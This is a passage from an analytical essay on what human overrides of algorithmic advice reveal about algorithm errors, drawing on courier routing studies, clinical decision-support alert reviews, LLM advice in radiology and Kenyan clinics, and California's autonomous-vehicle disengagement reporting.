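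The strong effect of distance is odd, because a courier who wants to finish early should care about time. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret it as a preference for completing a delivery quickly, which leads couriers to go to the nearest stop first and then have long drives between the stops they left behind. By the model's predictions, the couriers' rounds took 91% longer than the computed ones on average. A few very bad rounds raise this average, and the median excess was 54%. Only about 6% of rounds were at least as fast as the computed order.

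Rounds that look so slow would make sense if the couriers knew about traffic missing from the model. In that case, the rounds with the longest predicted times should have taken less time than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul looked for this pattern and found no correlation. The median round took 51% longer than predicted.

The study still can't show that these couriers wrongly overrode an algorithm. The researchers didn't know which navigation tools the couriers had, if any, and computed the optimum themselves. They also had no information about customers or packages. A customer who gets home at six, an office that shuts for lunch or a heavy parcel in front of the van door can justify an order that looks wasteful on a map. Couriers may also have gone to near stops first because, as the researchers point out, short hops reduce the risk of traffic changing on the way. The preference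 for short hops was indeed stronger in the evening rush hour.

The method probably also makes the computed rounds look better than they are. Ten stops can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, and the solver picks the one with the lowest predicted time. The predictions are imperfect. On new data, the model explained about 60% of the variation in speed. The solver therefore tends to pick an order whose time the model has underestimated. Nobody drove these orders, and they might have overrun their predictions by even more than the couriers' rounds did. The 54% is better read as an upper estimate of the habit's effect, although such a strong and consistent preference for near stops is hard to explain by missing data alone.

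### Departures from a plan that crews had

*Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018) covers a year of deliveries by a soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States. Unlike the Shanghai study, it had a record of what the company had planned. In an early poster, *Route Plan Deviations in Last-Mile Delivery*, Phillips and Li (2018) hoped to extract the "superior information of delivery crews" and use it to improve later plans.

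In the final results, crews departed from the planned order of stops in 75% of 55,525 rounds. Li and Phillips measured straight lines between the stops so that the choice of streets would not affect the comparison, and found that the crews' orders were 2.6% longer than the planned ones. They concluded that the departures did not add economic value.

American crews departed from the plan on 80% of rounds but added only 1.7% to the distance when they did. Mexican crews departed on 46% of rounds and added 12.1%. An operator who looked only at override rates would wrongly worry more about the American crews. Saving a few minutes at a loading bay would be enough to justify a 1.7% longer route, but Li and Phillips measured distance rather than time, so they couldn't have detected such savings.

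Crews with more customers on a round, or with customers spread over more postal districts, departed from the plan more often and added proportionally more distance when they did. The Shanghai data show the same tendency, with a median excess in predicted time of 29% on short rounds and 80% on long ones. We would expect this if drivers know their streets but can't work out the best order for many stops in their heads. An override with three stops left is therefore less likely to be a miscalculation than one made at the depot with 40 packages in the van.

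In *Data-Driven Analysis of Couriers' Routing Behaviors in a Meal Delivery System*, Yu (2025) compared the paths meal couriers took with the ones their system had suggested. The study found that deviations were common but that most couriers stayed close to the suggested path.

### When a refusal is a return to habit

Drivers may also refuse a route simply because they always take another one. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this habit in a mathematical model of an evacuation. A planner recommends routes to groups of travellers, and each traveller either follows the recommendation or reverts to a default route to the same destination. The default represents the familiar route, which the model assumes is the fastest one on empty roads.

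People's willingness to follow a recommended route depends on how much longer it is, how familiar and congested it is, and how well recent recommendations have turned out. The weights of these factors are unknown at first, so the planner estimates them from the routes people take.

A driver's choice of route shows whether they follow the app only when the app recommends something other than their default route. Suppose a courier takes the High Street by default. If the app recommends the High Street and the courier takes it, the operator learns nothing about compliance, because a courier who ignores the app would have done the same. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. If the app recommends a side street instead, an obedient courier takes it and one who ignores the app stays on the High Street, so the operator can tell them apart. Guo and colleagues therefore leave out every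 recommendation that coincides with the default when they update the planner's beliefs.

An operator who counts trips where the app recommends the driver's usual route will greatly overestimate how much people trust the app. Suppose the app recommends a courier's usual route on 70 trips out of 100, and the courier accepts half of the other 30 recommendations. Agreement will be 85%, although the courier follows the app only half of the time when it recommends a different route. For the same reason, the 47% agreement in Shanghai is weak evidence of obedience, because the nearest stop, where the courier would have gone anyway, is often also the next stop in the computed order.

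Guo and colleagues assume that the number of travellers who refuse a route carries no additional information about the state of the roads, which the planner estimates from separate, noisy traffic measurements. If a hundred people refused the recommended road because they had heard that a tree had fallen across it, the planner would only lower its estimate of how willing people are to take advice. The assumption keeps the mathematics manageable by letting the planner learn about people and roads separately. But it excludes the most useful overrides, which come from travellers who know something about the roads that the planner doesn't. Guo and colleagues tested their method only on simulated travellers, using a highway network in eastern Massachusetts, so they provide no evidence that refusals are mostly habit.

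The model can help identify overrides that habit can't explain. For example, a courier might turn off the High Street even though it is both their usual route and the one the app recommended. Or they might reject a recommended side street and take a third road they have never used. Neither can happen in the basic version of the model, but in real logs both are good candidates for broken-leg cases, in which the courier knows something the app doesn't.

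### Telling knowledge from habit

A single GPS trace rarely shows why a driver left the route, but a large set of traces can. If many drivers who don't know one another leave the route at the same place, the most likely reason is something about the place. This inference is weaker if the drivers all work from one depot, because they may share a trainer or a way of loading the van. It is stronger if the drivers also start and stop leaving the route on particular dates, which fits roadworks better than habit.

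Experience is another clue, since people learn an area by working in it. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite 2019 research by Mao and colleagues in which drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. In their own data, couriers with more days on the job gave less weight to distance, so the preference for the nearest stop looks more like something couriers unlearn than knowledge they gain. Couriers with more than 11 days of experience had a mean excess in predicted time of 83%, against 125% for newer ones, but the medians were almost identical, at 54% and 55%. Experience seems to have prevented the worst rounds without much improving ordinary ones, though 11 days is not much experience.

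A company could learn more by tracking how often a veteran courier overrides the app after moving to a new district. Any preference for nearby stops would persist, but the courier would not yet know the district's gates and parking spaces. If the courier overrides the app as often in the first week as before the move, most of the earlier overrides were probably not based on local knowledge.

The most direct test is to compare the driver's trip time with those of drivers who followed the recommendation between the same two points at about the same time. Predicted time is a poor substitute because the prediction may contain the error the driver was avoiding. According to Google's original map, for example, everyone who drove through the open gate in Nottingham had chosen a worse route than the long, narrow detour.

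## Clinicians who dismiss alerts and recommendations

In hospitals, pharmacists and doctors read patients' records afterwards to judge whether a colleague had good reason to dismiss a prescription warning. If so, they count the override as appropriate. Most of these reviews concern rule-based software, which compares each order with fixed lists, and they are now mainly of historical interest. But unlike most of the driving studies, they assess whether individual overrides were justified.

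### From alert to verdict

*A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and colleagues, 2016) examined three years of alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and 36 primary care practices. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software showed an alert if the patient's allergy record listed the same drug, a drug from the same group (such as penicillin when the doctor ordered amoxicillin), or one from a related group that might cause the same reaction. In the hospital, the doctor could cancel the order, or keep it and type a reason. In primary care, the doctor chose a reason from a menu.

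Clinicians overrode 81% of the 158,023 alerts. A pharmacist drew a random sample of 200 overrides from the hospital and 50 from the primary care practices, and other clinicians reviewed them independently. For new prescriptions, the reviewers considered an override appropriate if the patient's record confirmed the doctor's stated reason. They judged 96.5% of the hospital overrides and 94% of the primary care overrides appropriate.

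Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction for chance matters because two reviewers who each approved 96.5% of overrides at random would agree on 93% of them. Kappa was 0.76 for the hospital sample and 0.86 for the practices. At that approval rate, a kappa of 0.76 corresponds to about 98% agreement.

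However, two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, because they read the same record. In all three of the primary care overrides they judged inappropriate, the doctor had chosen "other" and typed nothing, and the reviewers could not confirm that the patient had taken the drug safely before. If a patient had told the doctor this during the visit, the override was sound, but the reviewers still counted it as inappropriate because nobody had written it down.

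The sample also contained few of the most serious alerts. Hospital clinicians overrode 1,682 warnings of anaphylaxis, a potentially fatal allergic reaction, but such warnings accounted for only three of the 193 hospital overrides that the reviewers approved.

An appropriate override doesn't always mean that the alert was wrong. A doctor may accept that two drugs interact, prescribe both because the patient needs them, and order extra blood tests. At one hospital, reviewers examined a sample of alerts that advised against a drug because of the patient's weak kidneys. They judged 29.6% of the alerts warranted and 76.5% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians had overridden every alert in the sample, so at least 6% of the alerts were both warranted and appropriately overridden.

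Software logs can also miss overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. These were passive alerts, which appear beside the order and need no response. The log recorded 200 as overridden and 182 as heeded. But in 155 of those 182 cases, doctors prescribed the patient the same thing again within 48 hours, so the team counted them as overrides too. The reviewers considered only 7.3% of the alerts clinically relevant, but the study covered only 20 drugs, chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts.

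### Similar override rates, opposite verdicts

AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study by Karen Nanji and colleagues of several kinds of alert for hospital inpatients. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. This share varied widely by type of alert. Reviewers approved 98% of the overrides for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's age and 2.2% for alerts that suggested one because of the patient's kidney function.

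Override rates do not show these differences. In an outpatient study of 157,483 alerts, also led by Nanji, clinicians overrode 78% of the kidney alerts, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. The table compares the kidney alerts with three other groups of alerts.

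| Alert | Setting | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Reviewed overrides that were appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | Boston primary care, 2009–2011 | 77% | 94% |
| Weak kidneys | Outpatient clinics | 78% | 12% |
| Weak kidneys, dose change | One hospital, 2017–2018 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | Six intensive-care units, 2016–2017 | 2.3% | 14% |

The first two rows have almost the same override rate, but most of the allergy overrides were justified and most of the kidney overrides were not. A hospital that looked only at the rates would treat both alerts the same way.

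In the third row, clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The overrides were still mostly appropriate, because reviewers considered only 12.5% of the alerts warranted. A high share of appropriate overrides therefore doesn't show that clinicians can tell warranted alerts from unwarranted ones. To measure this ability, reviewers would also have to judge the alerts clinicians accepted, and most of these studies did not review those.

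The verdict on kidney alerts reversed between the second and third rows. Hospitals had switched from software they built and refined themselves to commercial products. At Brigham and Women's, staff had tailored the old kidney alerts to be as specific as possible. After the switch, reviewers examined overrides of kidney alerts in intensive care and found that about half concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The old system had no active alerts for electrolytes, and the reviewers considered the new ones clinically insignificant.

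The last row shows that overrides aren't necessarily well considered just because they're rare. Clinicians accepted nearly all of the alerts about older patients, and reviewers rejected most of the overrides, although there were only 21.

Clinicians who frequently override alerts can also be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) sampled drug-interaction overrides from the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the 496 sampled overrides appropriate, even though the hospitals had already screened out many unimportant alerts.

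### Harm after an override

The intensive-care study in the table also measured injuries. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know these verdicts, then judged whether the drug had harmed the patient. They found 16.5 definite or possible injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

This sixfold difference is the best evidence here that the reviewers' verdicts have some validity, but it may be exaggerated. Only four of the 56 injuries were definite. Most of the serious injuries involved a long QT interval, a measurement from the heart's electrical trace that indicates a risk of dangerous rhythms. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier QT interval when they judged the override, and an interval above 500 milliseconds after the override counted as an injury. An override could therefore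 look both inappropriate and harmful because the patient's interval was already long. One patient who died after a cardiac arrest had an interval of 535 milliseconds on admission.

Reviewers at another academic health centre examined overrides of drug-interaction alerts. They approved only one of 193 overrides of the most severe alerts, which the centre had previously classed as "hard stops". For less severe but still high-priority alerts, they approved 68.7% of a sample of 371 from 15,125 overrides. Weighted by the number of overrides in each group, the overall approval rate is about 68%. The unweighted rate of 45.4% is misleading because the reviewers examined every override in the severe group but only a small sample of the others.

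When the patient received the drug, an adverse event followed 9.4% of the inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of the appropriate ones, so reviewers usually found no injury even after an inappropriate override. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no injuries after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that should not be combined. That sample is too small to rule out a risk. If 5% of such overrides caused an injury, about one in nine samples of that size would still contain none.

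A doctor who overrides a warranted alert will often see the patient do well, and may conclude that the alert was unnecessary. But one patient escaping harm is weak evidence that the risk in the alert was absent.

### Alert fatigue

People who see many irrelevant alerts tend to ignore the important ones too, which researchers call alert fatigue. Inferring an AI error from an override assumes, first, that the person weighed the suggestion, and alert fatigue undermines that assumption. If a doctor dismisses every kidney alert by reflex, the dismissals are not evidence that any particular alert was wrong, even if nine in ten were.

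Fatigue and good judgement are difficult to tell apart in the data. After Brigham and Women's switched to commercial software, the number of alerts rose about fivefold and override rates rose for some types of alert. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would losing the old system's tailoring, since worse alerts deserve more overrides. In a decade of allergy alerts from two large hospitals, clinicians overrode 89.7% of repeated alerts and 77.4% of first-time ones. They may have stopped reading the repeated alerts, or they may have considered the first alert properly and seen no reason to reconsider.

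Nurses may override alerts because of fatigue. According to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. But the study was partly based on self-reports and couldn't establish that the alerts were the cause.

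There is also good evidence that clinicians are selective about which alerts they dismiss. The intensive-care staff who overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts overrode only 2.3% of alerts about older patients.

Alerts about sulfonamides provide an even better test. This family of drugs includes some antibiotics as well as non-antibiotics such as the diuretic furosemide. Slight and colleagues cite research in which patients who had reacted to a sulfonamide antibiotic were no more likely to react to a non-antibiotic sulfonamide than to penicillin. An allergy alert is therefore much more likely to be warranted for the antibiotics than for the other drugs. Primary care clinicians overrode 24.5% of alerts for the antibiotics and 81.9% of alerts for the non-antibiotics. If we treat the first group of alerts as right and the second as wrong, the likelihood ratio is about 3.3.

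That is only a rough estimate, because some patients with a recorded antibiotic allergy don't have one. It also measures how well clinicians distinguish between types of alert. They could produce the same ratio if they learned that the furosemide alert is useless and dismissed it for every patient, including the rare one who would react. Their overrides would then be good evidence against the rule but tell us almost nothing about whether a particular patient would react.

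### What clinicians type into the box

Clinicians' written reasons can help distinguish considered overrides from reflexive ones, but the design of the form influences what they write. In Slight and colleagues' data, hospital doctors, who had an empty box to fill in, wrote some version of "physician aware" for 17.2% of overrides, while primary care doctors, who had a menu, gave that reason for only 0.1%. In both settings, the most common reason, given for about 57% of overrides, was that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. Of the five causes, this is missing context, and the remedy is to correct the patient's allergy list.

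Hospitals often store the comments clinicians write when they override alerts without anyone reading them. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, the group that includes Brigham and Women's, noticed by chance that some were angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, investigated all 120 alert rules that had received at least ten comments. They read up to 50 comments for each rule and checked the complaints against patients' records and the rule's logic. Of these rules, 62 were broken, meaning at least one alert had fired when it shouldn't have under the rule. Another 13 worked as written but left out important information. Together, these 75 rules made up more than a quarter of all active rules in the system.

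One rule was meant to warn doctors if a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) in place of a number. One doctor commented that the patient's potassium was 4.3, above the rule's limit of 3.0. After the team repaired the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended beta blockers for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software listed it under a different class of drug. One clinician responded "you are stupid", and another wrote "He is on beta blocker!"

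Aaron and colleagues also tested whether software could find the faulty rules. The content of clinicians' comments was much more informative than their frequency. Of the 20 rules that clinicians commented on most often, only eight were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Ranking the rules by the proportion of comments with annoyed words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A simple statistical classifier, trained on comments that a person had labelled, put 17 there.

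A clinician's complaint that an alert is wrong still needs checking. Reviewers at another institution examined overrides where the clinician had chosen "Inaccurate warning" as the reason. They approved 40 of the 48 overrides of allergy alerts, but none of the 15 overrides of drug interaction alerts.

Many of the comments clinicians leave when they override an alert are unrelated to any error in the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again. In written comments, some disagreed with the recommendation, but others left the decision to another doctor or complained that the alert interrupted their work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive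 Alerts* describes an alert meant for doctors admitting a patient that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. In such a case, the advice may be correct, but the doctor who sees it can't do much about it.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a language model to summarise thousands of comments so that hospital staff could improve the alerts. A summary can point staff to a possible fault, but they still have to check the patient's record, as Aaron and colleagues did.

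### When the advice comes from a language model

A language model can comment on a whole case, so its errors are harder to trace than a misread laboratory result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how well radiologists catch such errors. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. An override here is a diagnosis that differed from the model's first choice. The ranges in the table depend on whether the model's explanation was correct.

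| Format of the advice | Overrides of wrong diagnoses | Overrides of right diagnoses | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 69–75% | 10–19% | 3.7–7.6 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 20–37% | 12–25% | 0.8–3.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% | 7.6–11.6 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the model was wrong in 20% of all cases and in somewhere between 65% and 75% of the cases where doctors overrode it. With a list of five diagnoses, an override was much weaker evidence that the model was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others.

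The model alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists. In 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists would override about 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and between five and seven of the 80 right ones. To match the model, they would have to correct at least as many of the 14 wrong diagnoses as the right ones they overrode, and they evidently corrected fewer. An override can therefore be good evidence that the model is wrong even when the person's own answer is also wrong.

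The radiologists saw only the case description and images that the model received, so they had no local knowledge to draw on. Clinicians in a working clinic also see the patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. Staff could press a button to get advice from GPT-4o. In 62% of the consultations, staff did not change their notes in response, although reviewers found that 99% of the advice followed local guidelines.

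The reviewers considered 115 of the responses potentially harmful. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partially in 42, and not at all in 48. They therefore rejected harmful advice 42% of the time, less often than they left their notes unchanged overall. If the two rates were fully comparable, this would suggest a likelihood ratio below 1, making an override slight evidence that the advice was good. They aren't, because a clinician can use one part of a response and reject the harmful part, or leave the notes unchanged because the notes already agreed with the advice. Follow-up found no injuries from the harmful advice.

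A later version of the tool checked the notes automatically and showed a red alert for critical concerns. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the same clinics, in which a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. The panel considered 91.8% safe and appropriate, 4% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the advice fully, 57.3% partially and 23.2% not at all.

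The AI's low error rate limits how strongly these overrides can indicate that it was wrong. Even if the clinicians had completely rejected all 42 unsafe outputs, these would account for only 18% of the 232 complete rejections. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, but this figure includes decisions to follow the advice. Even if the panel considered every decision to follow the advice fully unjustified, it must still have faulted at least 65% of the full and partial rejections.

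Patients did not clearly do better with the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, treatment failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because this compares clinicians with and without the tool, it doesn't show whether patients did worse when a clinician rejected a particular red alert.

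Advice can also follow a guideline and still be wrong for the patient. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, critical-care physicians reviewed a language model's recommendations for 20 patients. They judged 95% to be consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. In six cases, the model left out clinically important information. The physicians were reviewing records and did not override anything, but their disagreements show why the 99% guideline agreement in Kenya does not mean that 99% of the advice was right.

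Newer systems may make fewer errors than the GPT-4 models in these studies. Agweyu and colleagues expect later versions to reason better than the one in their trial. If they do, a typical clinician's disagreement will be weaker evidence that the system is wrong. But a doctor may still override the system because of information that even a better model would lack, such as a nurse noticing that the patient looks worse than an hour ago or a relative mentioning a medicine that nobody recorded.

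### Hiding the alerts that people override

If clinicians dismiss nine alerts out of ten, one option is to predict which ones they will dismiss and stop showing them. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) instead describes machine learning meant to find extra conditions for each alert. For example, a reminder about cholesterol screening is almost never useful for a patient in a hospice, so the rule can exclude hospice patients. Staff can read each condition and decide whether it makes medical sense before adopting it.

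The method also found alerts that clinicians dismissed because of "downstream issues beyond the alerts themselves", the researchers told Medical Xpress (2024). For instance, doctors might dismiss a correct reminder to order a test because the clinic has no appointments for it. Hiding the reminder would spare doctors an interruption, but patients still wouldn't get the test.

A filter that hides whatever clinicians are likely to override is riskier. At the hospital where clinicians overrode every kidney alert, it would correctly predict every override and hide all 42,195 alerts from that year. Going by the reviewers' samples, this would spare clinicians about 36,000 unwarranted alerts but also hide about 6,100 warranted ones.

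At first, this might make no difference to patients, since clinicians weren't following the warranted alerts anyway. But the hospital would lose the chance to remove only the other 36,000 and so make the warranted ones useful. It would also stop collecting responses to the hidden alerts, so it couldn't tell if doctors started to need them, for example after a change in the drugs it stocks.

A filter can instead predict whether an alert applies to the patient. *A Large Language Model Screening Tool to Target Patients*, for example, uses a language model to select the patients for whom an alert should appear. A good filter of this kind would keep the 6,100 warranted kidney alerts even though clinicians dismissed them all. Its developers need people to check a sample of alerts against patients' records, which takes longer than counting clicks.

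## Safety drivers who take control of automated cars

Companies that test automated cars put trained employees called safety drivers behind the wheel to watch the road and take control if the car seems about to do something dangerous. When a doctor dismisses a drug alert, reviewers can read the patient's record a year later and see whether the patient came to harm. A safety driver's decision to take over is harder to judge, because there is usually no crash afterward whether or not the takeover was needed.

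A driver who waited to be sure of a crash would often be too late. Let p be the chance of a crash if the driver leaves the car alone, C the cost of the crash, and K the cost of taking over, such as an interrupted test and an uncomfortable jolt. The driver should take over when

p × C > K, or p > K / C

If a crash costs 1,000 times as much as a takeover, the threshold is 0.1%. A driver who sees a 1% chance that the car will fail to stop for a cyclist should therefore brake, while believing that the car would almost certainly have stopped. (The formula assumes that taking over removes the danger. If the driver would have to swerve into another lane, p should be the amount by which the takeover reduces the chance of a crash.)

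Suppose safety drivers took over 1,000 times, and that a crash is as bad as 1,000 takeovers. If the drivers had not taken over, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2% in 900 cases, 2% in 90 and 30% in ten. We would then expect between six and seven crashes (1.8 + 1.8 + 3), so more than 99% of the takeovers were needless in hindsight. The drivers were still right every time, because even a 0.2% chance of a crash is twice as bad as a takeover. In total, the 1,000 takeovers prevented expected harm equal to that of 6,600 takeovers.

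Precautionary takeovers fail the fourth premise of the argument from override to error, because the driver is guarding against a small risk. A takeover shows that the driver put the chance of a crash above 0.1%, not that the driver expected one. A decision to leave the car alone is a more reliable guide to whether it would have crashed. Suppose the car would crash in ten of 10,000 situations, and an attentive driver takes over in nine of those ten and in 500 of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is about 18, but only nine of the 509 takeovers, or 1.8%, prevented a crash. Of the 9,491 situations in which the driver did nothing, one ended in a crash, or about 0.01%.

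A takeover that prevented no crash may still indicate an error. A car that drifts over the line has driven badly even if the next lane is empty. Many more takeovers indicate errors if "wrong" means breaking a traffic rule than if it means causing a crash.

### What companies reported to California

California has let companies test automated cars with a driver since 2014, and for years it was the main public source of data on takeovers. Companies with a test permit reported each year how many miles they had driven in automated mode, and when and why that mode had to be switched off, which is called a disengagement. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of the term. The definition covered deactivations after the technology detected a failure, and those where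 safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, it covered deactivations needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

When a car detects a failure and switches off its own automated driving, no human has overridden it. In October 2021 a test car run by Pony.ai, a self-driving company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of such a shutdown. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, federal investigators traced the problem to tiny rounding differences, which a diagnostic function could wrongly flag as an error in the car's location. The shutdown was good evidence of a software fault, but it gave no evidence of what anyone thought of the car's driving. A count of disengagements that includes both these shutdowns and takeovers by drivers therefore can't be used as an override rate.

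In the last full reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, companies logged more than 9 million test miles, of which 4.19 million were driverless. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* gives totals of 9.1 million miles for 2023 and 4.5 million for 2024. It attributes the drop to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, moving its cars from testing to commercial service, where companies didn't have to file disengagement reports. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so the reports must have missed most of the automated driving in the state.

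### Why the rates were not comparable

A company's miles per disengagement depend partly on where its cars drive, so the figure is a poor way to rank companies. A car that circles a quiet suburb will give its driver fewer reasons to take over than one that crosses central San Francisco at rush hour, and a statewide mileage total doesn't separate the two kinds of driving.

Companies also had to decide which takeovers were "required" for safety. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old reports as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the legal definition was narrower. A driver who switched to manual control to park at the depot had nothing to report, and braking because of a 0.2% risk was a borderline case.

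Google's first report to the state, from late 2015, shows how much the number of overrides can depend on the definition. The company, whose car project later became Waymo, said its test drivers disengaged the system thousands of times a year, but it classed only 69 takeovers over 14 months as required for safe operation. When Google simulated those 69 cases without the driver stepping in, the car touched something in 13 of them, including traffic cones in two.

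The instructions companies give their drivers matter as much. Imagine two companies that test identical cars on identical streets. One tells its drivers to take over whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 0.1%, and they take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. The other sets the threshold at 1%, and its drivers take over 20 times in the same distance. The second company's cars seem five times as reliable, although they drive no better and its tests are more dangerous.

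A company can lower its disengagement rate by improving its software, but also by picking easier roads, classing more takeovers as routine or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Any of these would improve its place in public rankings. The trend within one company could also mislead. If a company moves its most reliable cars into commercial service and keeps the experimental ones in testing, its rate may rise while its cars improve.

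### From disengagements to system failures

In 2024 the California DMV was planning to collect disengagement reports more often, and SFMTA (2024), San Francisco's transportation agency, welcomed a draft that would have made them monthly. The industry opposed monthly reports, and in December 2025 the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* proposed dropping the reports altogether. The state adopted that change on 28 April 2026, along with other rules that the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

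Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver acted in response to a system failure. The rules define such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis", including when its performance is degraded. For tests with a driver, companies report these failures every month, with the time, coordinates and a cause such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users. For driverless cars, they instead report immobilizations, in which a car stops in an active traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it.

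The DMV wrote that it dropped the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It argues that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons that do not indicate a failure, especially during tests. The department wants data on actual problems with the cars rather than on operational decisions and "conservative safety practices". Its explanation relies on comments from the industry, which had called disengagements the measure least directly connected to safety.

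The department is right that a count of precautionary takeovers is a poor measure of how often a car would have crashed. A regulator that judged companies by that count would also give them a reason to make their drivers less cautious. But under the new rule, the company works out why the driver took over before anyone outside sees the event. Suppose a car starts to turn across a cyclist's path and the safety driver grabs the wheel. Every sensor and computer is working, but the software has misjudged the cyclist's speed. The company could report a software failure, or it could argue that a single misjudgement isn't a malfunction that prevents reliable driving on a sustained basis. If the second reading prevails, the reports will omit a takeover that meets all four premises.

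San Francisco's transport agency raised a similar objection in its comments on the December draft (SFMTA, 2025). It did "not necessarily oppose" the replacement, but thought the new term was perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement" because it seemed "entirely subjective". The agency asked to see the reporting template to check whether it would make the term more precise. The DMV replied that it had included the templates in the rulemaking package. Los Angeles's transport department also asked for a clearer definition of system failure.

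The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association had the opposite worry, that regulators could read the rule as covering every takeover. The DMV assured it that only responses to system failures count. Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary wanted to exclude events that were not critical, but the DMV refused, saying a narrower rule could miss safety-critical events.

The quality of the reports may depend on how companies describe causes. In one passage of its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department wants a description detailed enough for a non-technical reader to understand the circumstances, but in its reply to the industry association, it says that companies can select a category instead of writing a free-form narrative. A reader would learn very little about the cyclist from "software issue". In the Boston hospital group's study of alert comments, what clinicians wrote was a much better guide to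 faulty rules than how often they commented, and the same could well be true of safety drivers.

### Who will see the new data

Several critics were more concerned about access to data than about the choice of measure. SFMTA said a two-week comment period left it no time to address some issues, including a shift away from the state's tradition of publishing data on road events, which independent researchers had used. The California council of the Service Employees International Union wanted the state to publish all crash reports, violations and system failures, and to give cities real-time access to unredacted data. Los Angeles also asked for unredacted data, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority said local planners needed public data on system failures, immobilizations and hard braking.

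The DMV answered that raw reports could reveal trade secrets, sensitive safety information or personal data. It told Los Angeles that it would continue to publish aggregated data and offer versions that people can filter by city or county "where feasible". Companies must submit both redacted and unredacted reports and justify what they want to keep confidential. The public may be able to follow a trend in aggregated data, but can't use a monthly total to check whether a company classified a particular takeover correctly.

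However, the new rules also cover cars that the old reports left out. Companies in commercial service must now report their mileage every quarter. They must also report immobilizations or, for cars that still rely on a human to take over when asked, system failures. The regulator may therefore learn more about the cars that carry most of the passengers, even if the public learns less about each takeover in testing.

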